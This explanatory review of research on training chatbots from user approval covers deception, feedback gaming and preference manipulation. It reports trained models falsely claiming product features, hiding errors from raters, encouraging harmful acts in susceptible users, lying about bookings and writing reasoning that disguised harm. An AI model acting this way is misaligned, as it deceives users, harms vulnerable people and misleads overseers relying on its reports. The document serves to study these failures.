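The misleading reply leaves the customer $578 worse off than the honest one, but at the end of the conversation it looks $522 better. Customers who compare the two replies at that point will mostly choose the misleading one, so the reward model will learn to score it higher. If they compared the replies after trying to watch a 3D film, they would choose the honest one.

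A customer can be suspicious of the assistant and still prefer the misleading reply. If the customer thinks the cheaper set plays 3D films with probability $p$, they expect to gain $1{,}100p - 353$ dollars from buying it. That exceeds $225 once $p$ is above 0.53, so they need only think the claim slightly more likely than not to be true.

The assistant could raise its rating without changing what the customer buys or how the purchase turns out. For example, it could sell them the more expensive set and claim, without any evidence, that the set will last twenty years.

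### Training with simulated hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether this happens in training and whether later feedback prevents it. They built chatbots that advised customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation the customer had one firm requirement and chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see the features. Sometimes the listing left a feature unspecified, so neither knew it.

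The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to two chatbots, decided what to buy and then said which service it preferred. With immediate feedback, it stated its preference straight after the conversations, whereas with hindsight feedback it first learned whether the item it had bought met the requirement. The researchers call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) because a model simulates the outcomes, so no one has to experience them.

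They measured the customer's true utility separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying something suitable scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scored 1. They trained chatbots with DPO and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

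| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight from a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced nearly perfect satisfaction but left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. With hindsight feedback, both rose. The restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern. A third training method, SimPO, gave a utility of 0.16 with hindsight feedback.

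The television prices above come from one of the test conversations. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that all three sets could play 3D films, although the listing for the $953 set didn't specify this. The customer bought that set. The chatbot trained with hindsight pointed out the gap in the listing and recommended the $1,475 set.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use two versions of the Llama-3-8B chatbot, both trained with DPO. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

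| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one.

In a follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at what the chatbots trained on immediate feedback had learned to say. They made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, in which the cheapest item had the requested feature, lacked it, or had a listing that didn't specify it. When the feature was absent, training raised the rate at which Llama-3-8B claimed it was present from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the feature was unspecified, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers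 also asked the model multiple-choice questions and measured the probabilities it gave to the answers. These suggested that it hadn't become much more confused about the products, but that its claims to customers no longer matched its own estimates.

These experiments are good evidence for the forecast mechanism, but they come from one research group and used small models trained on a single narrow signal. A leading chatbot's training includes other signals that can penalise false claims. The human study also avoided most of the hard questions about welfare, because the researchers told participants what their requirements were, the purchases were imaginary, and the outcome arrived within minutes.

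The training data came from a simulated customer whose realism was checked in only ten scenarios. In all ten, it preferred the same one of two chatbots as the majority of 30 people. A simulator that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

### Why the simulator can be wrong

It may seem odd to correct a customer's forecast with a forecast from another model. Liang and colleagues write the value of a conversation to a rater who must guess the outcome as

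$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)]$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $U(s)$ is the utility the person can expect from there, and $b$ is what the person believes about $s$ after the conversation. The chatbot can influence $b$. Hindsight simulation replaces $b$ with the simulator's beliefs, which the chatbot can't influence if the simulator never sees the conversation. The simulator may still be wrong, but persuasive language won't make it more wrong.

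In the television example, suppose the simulator is right about each set's 3D feature with probability $q$. The average simulated gain is $1{,}100q - 875$ dollars after the honest reply and $747 - 1{,}100q$ after the misleading one. The honest reply has the higher average gain when $q$ is above 0.74, so the simulator can be wrong at random about a quarter of the time and still favor honesty. This fits the finding that a weaker simulator, the untrained chatbot's own model, still produced positive utility.

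Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. A simulator that always assumed cheap televisions play 3D films would reward the chatbot for recommending them, even though no one had manipulated the simulator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that if an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, an agent that is capable enough across different situations will learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of the truth. Some risk remains even when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, if it would make them elsewhere.

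### Raters who see only part of what happened

An earlier theory, from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), concerns raters who can't see everything the system has already done. In one example, an AI agent installs software for a user who sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages. When the log contains no message about a program, the user can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one. If the user thinks hiding is unlikely, they will rate the clean log above one that shows an error, and RLHF will teach the agent to hide errors.

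Write $J(\pi)$ for the true average value of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for its average value as it appears to the rater. The rater overestimates some results and underestimates others. If $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the average sizes of these errors, then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

If the policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the policy that is truly best, the left side is larger for the policy that looks best. The right side must then be larger too, so $E^+$ is higher, $E^-$ is lower, or both.

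Lang and colleagues call the first change deceptive inflation. The misleading shop assistant is an example because it raises the customer's overestimate from $0 to $1,100. In the second, which they call overjustification, the system gives up real value to show that it has done well. Their example is a student who spends a whole meeting proving to an adviser that last week's work was good, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

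A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could sometimes correct for some of this. But a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer cannot learn from any number of ratings how much the user minds the suppression. In a small test with a simulated rater, standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in any of four cases. A version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

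Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, developed this idea further, starting from an old experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball and raters watching a video thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knows about the mistake can treat the approval as evidence that people like grasping, and reward actual grasping instead. In the same way, a high rating for the $953 television would count as approval of a cheap set that plays 3D films, which this one is not. This would correct the rating without waiting for the outcome.

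The difficulty is finding out what raters believe. Lang and Forré show that people's values can be determined from their feedback if their beliefs about what they are shown vary enough to cover every possible combination of relevant features. They suggest using large AI models to approximate those beliefs, but haven't tested this.

### Asking again later

Real users can also rate a reply again after acting on it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE for this purpose. It detects chatbot conversations on nine topics, including shopping, travel and relationships, and asks for a rating. If the user later opens an email, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows them the old exchange and asks them to rate it again. It also asks whether they will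 share their browsing history from the time in between, which can show, for instance, that they compared several hotels before booking.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 conversations, rose in 8, and stayed the same in 31. Ratings of accuracy and clarity also mostly fell. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their ratings after reading several papers on the subject.

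The numbers are weak evidence that trust generally falls. The drop in trust had a p-value of 0.045, but the researchers tested five qualities. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 23% of the time. Answering repeated surveys also made one participant more critical of chatbots. The study does show that a developer could collect second ratings in ordinary use, although the researchers didn't train a model on them.

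In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) want developers to consider consequences much further ahead. They define alignment myopia as a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. They review research on thinking skills, relationships, emotions and identity, and find that the same use of AI can help now and do harm over time. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, for example, AI first made them more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise.

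Gradual harms of this kind are hard to correct by having users rate each reply a second time. Suppose a drafted message saves a user effort worth 1 point but leaves them slightly less able to write the next 100 messages alone, a loss of 0.02 points on each. The total loss is 2 points, so the draft did more harm than good. But a user who rated it again after the next message would see a gain of 1 point and a loss of 0.02.

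Denton and colleagues propose training on signals that cover whole conversations, months and years, but they don't test a method for doing so. They also warn that a longer time span is not enough if the developer measures the wrong thing. For example, recommender systems moved from counting clicks to predicting whether users would keep coming back, which can reward compulsive use as readily as use that benefits people.

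### The limits of waiting

A large developer could easily afford to collect delayed ratings when the outcome comes quickly. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 training comparisons for each task. Collecting 10,000 pairs of before-and-after ratings at BITE's rate would take about 1,130 people two weeks. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid participants between $40 and $100 each, so payments would total between $45,000 and $113,000. Following people for years would cost far more, and the developer might have replaced the chatbot by the time the results arrived.

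The longer the consequences last, the longer one has to wait before asking for a rating. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback given after $N$ steps approaches feedback given with complete hindsight as $N$ grows. The consequences still unseen amount to at most a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference between two outcomes, where $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If a step is a day and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a month of hindsight leaves at most 4% unseen. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, as it might be for a friendship, up to 73% can remain unseen.

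The longer researchers wait, the more things other than the chatbot can affect the outcome. If friendships survive 30% of the time after the angry draft and 70% after the other reply, as assumed for Nadia and Omar, a researcher could probably detect the difference by randomly assigning about 20 users to each reply. If the rates were 50% and 52%, each group would need about 10,000. Without random assignment, even that many might not be enough, because people who choose different advice may differ in other ways.

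Later ratings have errors too. People forget what they asked and which parts of the reply they used, so BITE shows them the exchange again. They are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Someone who follows sensible advice and has bad luck may blame the advice, and a chatbot trained on such ratings could become too cautious. Gebreegziabher and colleagues couldn't tell whether their participants' revisions came from better judgement, new expectations or hindsight bias. If the chatbot has changed what a person wants, the later rating will also reflect the new wants.

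People never notice some of the harms they suffer. In one failed case from the shopping experiments, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable option, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer bought it and found that the racks did adjust. The true utility was $770/950$, or 0.81, but the customer would not have learned from the outcome that they had paid too much.

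BITE could miss a lost friendship for a similar reason. A booking's confirmation email triggers the second rating, but no email arrives to trigger one when a friend stops writing.

### The part of the gap that timing can close

Suppose one could put ratings and welfare on the same scale. Write $R_0$ for a rating before the consequences, $R_1$ for one after them, and $W$ for the person's welfare. Then

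$$R_0 - W = (R_0 - R_1) + (R_1 - W)$$

Better timing can remove the first difference. It was 1.09 points on a five-point scale for the shopping chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and close to zero for the one trained with hindsight. The second difference was probably small in this case, because the researchers had told the buyers what they needed and the buyers could find out whether they had got it.

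Later ratings would also distinguish Nadia, who hoped to keep her friend, from Omar, who hoped to lose his. If both friendships ended, only Nadia's rating would fall. But later ratings might not reflect harm to the friends, and a person who had adjusted their preferences to what happened could give the same thumbs-up a year later.

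## Training that changes what people want

Collecting ratings later helps only if people's standards stay the same in the meantime, and using a chatbot for months can change them. A system rewarded for approval can therefore gain it either by serving the preferences people already have or by shifting those preferences towards something easier to serve.

Ines, a hypothetical writer, asks a chatbot in January for frank criticism of her novel. The chatbot praises every chapter instead. This annoys her at first, but by March she looks forward to the praise and would resent criticism. She rates the chatbot once a month on an invented scale, and her rating depends on what she wants at the time.

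| | Frank criticism | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Ines wants frankness | 4 | −5 |
| Ines wants praise | −10 | 10 |

Her rating of 10 in March is a sincere report of what she now prefers, but the chatbot helped to produce that preference.

Such a change can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains the chatbot on ratings from 100 writers, 70 of whom already want praise, and the chatbot can't distinguish them from the other 30. Praise gets an average rating of $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 5 = 5.5$ and criticism gets −5.8, so the chatbot learns to praise everyone. If two months of praise are enough to change a writer's taste, all 100 want praise by March, and the average rating rises from 5.5 to 10, which would look to the developer as if the chatbot had improved. Training compared replies only by the current month's ratings, but it changed what 30 people wanted.

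### A reward function that can change

Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that a system trained to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make them easier to satisfy, and researchers soon studied the effect in simulated recommender systems. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in a general form. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which a system acts, the world changes, and one fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, $\theta$. This covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else in the person that affects how they judge an action. An action $a_t$ can then change both the outside world $s$ and the person, with probabilities

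$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

and each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. For Ines, $\theta$ is either "wants frankness" or "wants praise", and the two rows of the table are the two reward functions.

They define a system as influencing someone if the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have under a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it has this effect. The definition doesn't mention intentions, and they deliberately include side effects, such as the change in the 30 writers.

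### Which self should judge

The system still needs a total to maximise, so someone has to decide whose standards apply to each month. Suppose two months of praise from the chatbot would change Ines's taste for the rest of the year, while criticism of her work would leave it unchanged.

| Judge | Total to maximise | Year of criticism | Year of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines in January | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | 48 | −60 |
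| Ines at the end of the year | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | 48 | 120 |
| Ines in each month | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | 48 | 90 |

Judging by the earlier self gives the result most people would want here. But it also holds Ines to her January request even if she later has a good reason to want something else, such as encouragement after a bereavement. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their example, Bob already believes conspiracy theories when training starts. The policy that is best by his initial standards keeps showing them to him and pulls him back if he loses interest.

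Following the earlier self's standards can also make the later self miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, which he dislikes for as long as it lasts.

Judging by the later self gives the system the most freedom to change people. Praise scores best as soon as it has changed Ines's taste, because she then approves of the months that annoyed her at the time. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is similar to this objective, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Hindsight feedback also relies on the later self, and it worked in the shopping experiments partly because the chatbot couldn't change what the buyer needed. For Ines, waiting until March to collect the rating would make the problem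 worse.

Scoring each month by Ines's preferences at the time favors praise over criticism for any period longer than five months. This method may seem fairest because it counts how satisfied she is at the time. Over $T$ months, a chatbot that praises her loses 10 points in total during the first two months and then gains 10 a month, for a total of $10T - 30$, while one that criticizes her gains $4T$. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change.

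Training the system to look only one step ahead would protect Ines, since praise scores badly in January. But it fails for clickbait, which scores higher now but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that looks further ahead avoids it. Looking only one step ahead also doesn't help the 30 writers outvoted by the other 70.

The sums also assume that a point represents the same amount of satisfaction before and after Ines's preferences change. If her 10 for praise represented only as much satisfaction as a 3 on her January scale, the year of praise would be worth only 20, and criticism would score higher. Whether a person's satisfaction can be compared across such changes is disputed.

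The most cautious objective requires every self to accept the policy. Carroll and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. They then choose among the policies that pass, ruling out any that could be better for one self without being worse for another. Suppose that doing nothing means offering no opinion on the novel, which scores 0 with both versions of Ines. With $c$ months of criticism and $p$ months of praise, the frank self requires $4c - 5p \ge 0$ and the praise-loving self requires $10p - 10c \ge 0$. Both hold only if $c$ and $p$ are zero. So the chatbot may not even give Ines the criticism she asked for, because a later self who may never exist would object.

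The rule restricts the chatbot less when the selves agree more. A reply that mixed criticism with encouragement might score 2 by one standard and 3 by the other, and the chatbot could then give that reply every month.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. Besides these four and the one-step version, they consider judging by the selves the person would have had without the system, forbidding the system to alter how the person develops, and judging by one privileged self, such as an ideally informed one. They conclude that all eight either risk unwanted influence or block too much help. Their conclusion rests on small invented examples and on their own judgments about which outcomes are acceptable, and they invite readers to dispute those judgments. But one counterexample is enough to show that an objective isn't safe in every case.

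### The simulated-feedback experiment

Later in 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a language model would learn from users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Language models played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected 160 conversations in each of four settings and trained the model on the ten best-rated as good examples and the ten worst-rated as bad ones.

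| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for something harmful, such as drinking or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks and recommend it |
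| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work. The trained model told her this was more like a loan and advised her on how to avoid attention. Training on simulated feedback also increased problematic behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

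In real therapy, many people would reward a chatbot for telling them a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with only some users susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving the others appropriate advice. This gets more reward than treating everyone alike, because the model can please susceptible users without annoying the rest.

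In the main version, the model received background notes that described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers found that almost any reliable clue was enough. When the only clue was that susceptible users preferred red to blue, the model learned to target people who liked red. When the two groups started with identical information, the model had to infer from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

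The researchers then tried to prevent this by mixing in standard safety data, but it had little effect in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Those tests were already unreliable, since the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse on them than the original.

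Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another model, GPT-4o-mini, worked better, but not reliably. The researchers tried four versions, and none was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the trained model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

When the researchers let the trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. A developer who relied on it to check whether the model was acting in users' interests would have been badly misled.

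The experiment is strong evidence that training on approval can lead a chatbot to find weaknesses in raters, but weaker evidence that it changes what people want. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the simulated therapy users wanted harmful encouragement from the start. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" partly because they thought "tampering" fit deeper and more lasting changes in people. They tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. They also concede that some simulations were unrealistic. In the advice setting, for example, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and could rate the chatbot higher for it.

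### Real users and larger models

By the time of this experiment, companies were already training chatbots on signals from real users. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Chai Research described training its chatbots to keep users engaged. In April 2025, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the flattery in GPT-4o. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict when users would give a reply a heart. Users did this for about one message in 1,000. The researchers combined the model's score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of a chatbot on live users.

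The version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version with no weight on them. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more. The models' tone became more positive and bubbly, while their scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training pushed too hard for hearts, the model started adding repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This shows that approval training can produce gaming outside simulations, though in a much milder form than Williams and colleagues found.

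The 28% could mean that the new tone suited tastes people already had, or that people came to like it. Meta could have distinguished these by switching every group to the ordinary chatbot after the test. If users of the bubbly version had then given it fewer hearts than other users did, that would probably have meant their standards had shifted.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens adapted three of the settings from 2024 and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the other users.

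Larger models were much less exploitative in the therapy setting, where the rank correlation between size and the harm gap was −0.84, but more exploitative in the advice and political settings, where the correlations were 0.81 and 0.72. Further tests traced the reversal partly to whether the model acted as a therapist or a general assistant, and partly to whether it was told that a user was susceptible or had to infer it. Larger models may be better at inferring susceptibility. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful, although a sycophancy test did in the advice setting.

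Eshuijs and colleagues also found that some larger therapy models earned high ratings with safe replies, by improving qualities such as tone and personalisation. So even when raters would reward harmful replies, training sometimes produces models that earn approval with safe ones.

The training method also affects how often harmful replies are rewarded. Suppose one reply in 100 is harmful and users like those replies best. Under the 2024 method, each batch of 160 replies would contain one or two harmful ones, which would make up about a sixth of the ten good examples. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, and about 95% of such groups would contain no harmful reply. They conclude that a model's existing safety gives some protection when it learns only from what it normally writes. The models were small by 2026 standards and the users were again simulated, so the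 results don't show how a leading chatbot would behave.

### Teaching, therapy and friendship

People often welcome influence on their own preferences. A good writing teacher might lead a student who wants only praise to ask for criticism. Therapy can weaken a desire to drink, and friends pass on their tastes in music without anyone complaining. A ban on all such influence would prevent tutors and therapists, whether human or AI, from doing much of what makes them useful.

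Carroll and colleagues show that welcome changes can't be distinguished from unwelcome ones using only the scores people give to each outcome. In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and in another, it can nudge Diana off the sofa to exercise. Before the change, Bob and Diana each give 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being influenced. Afterwards, each gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being influenced. Any formula that uses only these scores must give the same recommendation for both, though many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

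One could distinguish the cases by their results, since exercise is usually good for people and believing falsehoods usually isn't, but that requires a theory of welfare. The alternative is to ask whether the change came about in an acceptable way. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones, so a test can be too lax or too strict.

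### Tests of legitimate change

Disclosure would require developers to tell people how a system may change them. It seems many users would welcome this. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users, some because they wanted to make their own decisions and others because they worried about bias. But people can still be influenced when they know it is happening. Ines may realise that the chatbot flatters her and come to depend on it anyway. Developers also can't disclose side effects they haven't noticed. And requiring disclosure would be too strict a test for friendship, because friends rarely tell each other that they are changing each other's tastes, and often don't know it.

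Under the later endorsement test, influence is acceptable if people are glad of the change once it has happened. But the influence can itself produce the endorsement, as it does for Ines. A stricter test would be to ask her after a month without the chatbot, and after explaining how her taste had changed. That would catch a taste that faded without the chatbot, but not one that lasted. The test can also reject good influence. A patient who relapses may regret ever having tried to stop drinking, though the therapist did nothing wrong.

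Requiring the earlier self to agree as well would protect Ines, but it would stop the system from nudging Diana, who objects when she is tired. Diana could give permission in advance, when she feels energetic, but then somebody has to decide whether what she wants when energetic should override what she wants when tired, or the other way round.

A third test is whether people can still notice the influence, question it and reject it. It seems the most promising because it doesn't depend on whether they like the result. A good teacher's students learn to judge the teacher's advice, while a chatbot that only praises Ines gives her less and less practice at judging her own work. Still, she could ask for criticism at any time. She can reject the praise but no longer wants to, which is the same difficulty that adaptive preferences raise. Some good changes are also hard to reverse, as when someone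 who has learned to read can no longer choose to see a page as meaningless marks.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences relative to a baseline, with one cap on the total shift and another on each step. This would at least slow down unnoticed changes. But the distance measures they suggest don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Going from a 90% to a 10% chance of choosing frank criticism is as large a shift as going from 10% to 90%. Whether the limits allow good changes and prevent bad ones therefore depends largely on the baseline. For educational settings, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline, so a system could teach students to value criticism as a tutor would and stay well within the limits. The developer must still decide that the tutor's influence is the right standard.

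Developers can measure some of a model's influence on people without settling every dispute about which influence is legitimate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The experiments separately measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. A developer could train a model not to use those techniques even when it is unclear whether the resulting change is good.

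Detecting slow changes like Ines's takes a longer comparison, of the kind begun in trials of relationship-seeking AI. A researcher could randomly assign writers a frank or a flattering chatbot for three months, then ask both groups to choose between the same two reviews of a chapter. A difference between the groups would show that the chatbots had changed what the writers wanted. Finding out which group was better off would require another measure, such as whether independent editors thought the writers' next drafts had improved.

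## What users approve of and how they fare afterwards

Ines, Nadia and Omar are invented, and most of the training experiments described so far used ratings from simulated users. Researchers have also studied real people, by examining conversations that users had rated and by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. Most of this work covers a single conversation, though one large trial lasted four weeks.

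### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It might well have encouraged a user in a quarrel to send an angry message they were considering.

OpenAI had changed several things at once to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past chats and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests. One change added the thumbs signal, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal. OpenAI also saw memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

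Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of ordinary users tried the update, and their ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

OpenAI then watched the model in use for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the release the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a release, even when tests with users look good.

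This is a clear real-world case of users' approval misleading a developer, but it is weak evidence about thumbs ratings in particular. OpenAI published no figures and no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so the other changes may have mattered more. It also didn't measure how users fared. People's reactions helped to expose the problem as well as cause it, since user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it decided to withdraw the update. Millions of people who use a model for days and can complain in their own words may object to things that a small test group didn't mark down.

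### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues had enough data to test whether users give higher ratings when a chatbot may be leading them astray. They count a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. This standard is closer to informed preference than to a list of needs, because it uses the person's own values.

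A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Examples include a chatbot confirming a user's unfounded suspicion, passing judgement on the user's partner, or writing every message the user sends to that partner. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, including users expressing regret or acting on false beliefs.

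Their main sample was the 1.5 million Claude conversations mentioned earlier, all from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5, a larger one, rated the rest on a four-level scale. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk in conversations about relationships.

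Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and to have acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270). No users in this sample showed signs of having made value judgements that weren't their own. All these figures are probably too low, because they leave out regret that came later.

People with little other support may be more at risk. About a quarter of conversations showing moderate or severe dependence on Claude involved users whose other sources of support had collapsed. Actual harm was also more common in conversations where users were vulnerable, attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

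The researchers studied approval in a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share across all rated conversations.

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Potential for disempowerment, in any of the three forms | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
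| Signs that the user had acted against their values | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that wasn't theirs | Well below average |

Users tended to approve of conversations that put them at risk, and to disapprove when something had gone wrong and they knew it. Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers detected harm. They identified many of the harmful actions from statements of regret, and someone who has just told a chatbot that it made them do stupid things is unlikely to click thumbs-up. They identified many of the false beliefs from statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which usually come from satisfied users. A user who noticed a mistake but didn't mention it would appear in neither group.

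Even so, one simple explanation for the contrast is that people can only mark a chatbot down for harm they have noticed. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation. Some had ended relationships or lost money because of these beliefs, and had thanked Claude for its help.

The figures are observational, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who want validation may also give higher ratings whatever reply they get. The pattern was similar in every subject area, so it isn't just that people who ask about relationships give higher ratings than people who ask about software. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it can't show which reply the user liked.

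The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also rose over the year, especially after May 2025. This could have happened because developers were training on approval and approval favoured such conversations, because more vulnerable people had started giving ratings, or because users had become more willing to confide in Claude. The researchers couldn't tell these explanations apart.

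### What a trained reward model favours

Developers don't usually train directly on clicks, so Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of reward model that developers do use. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

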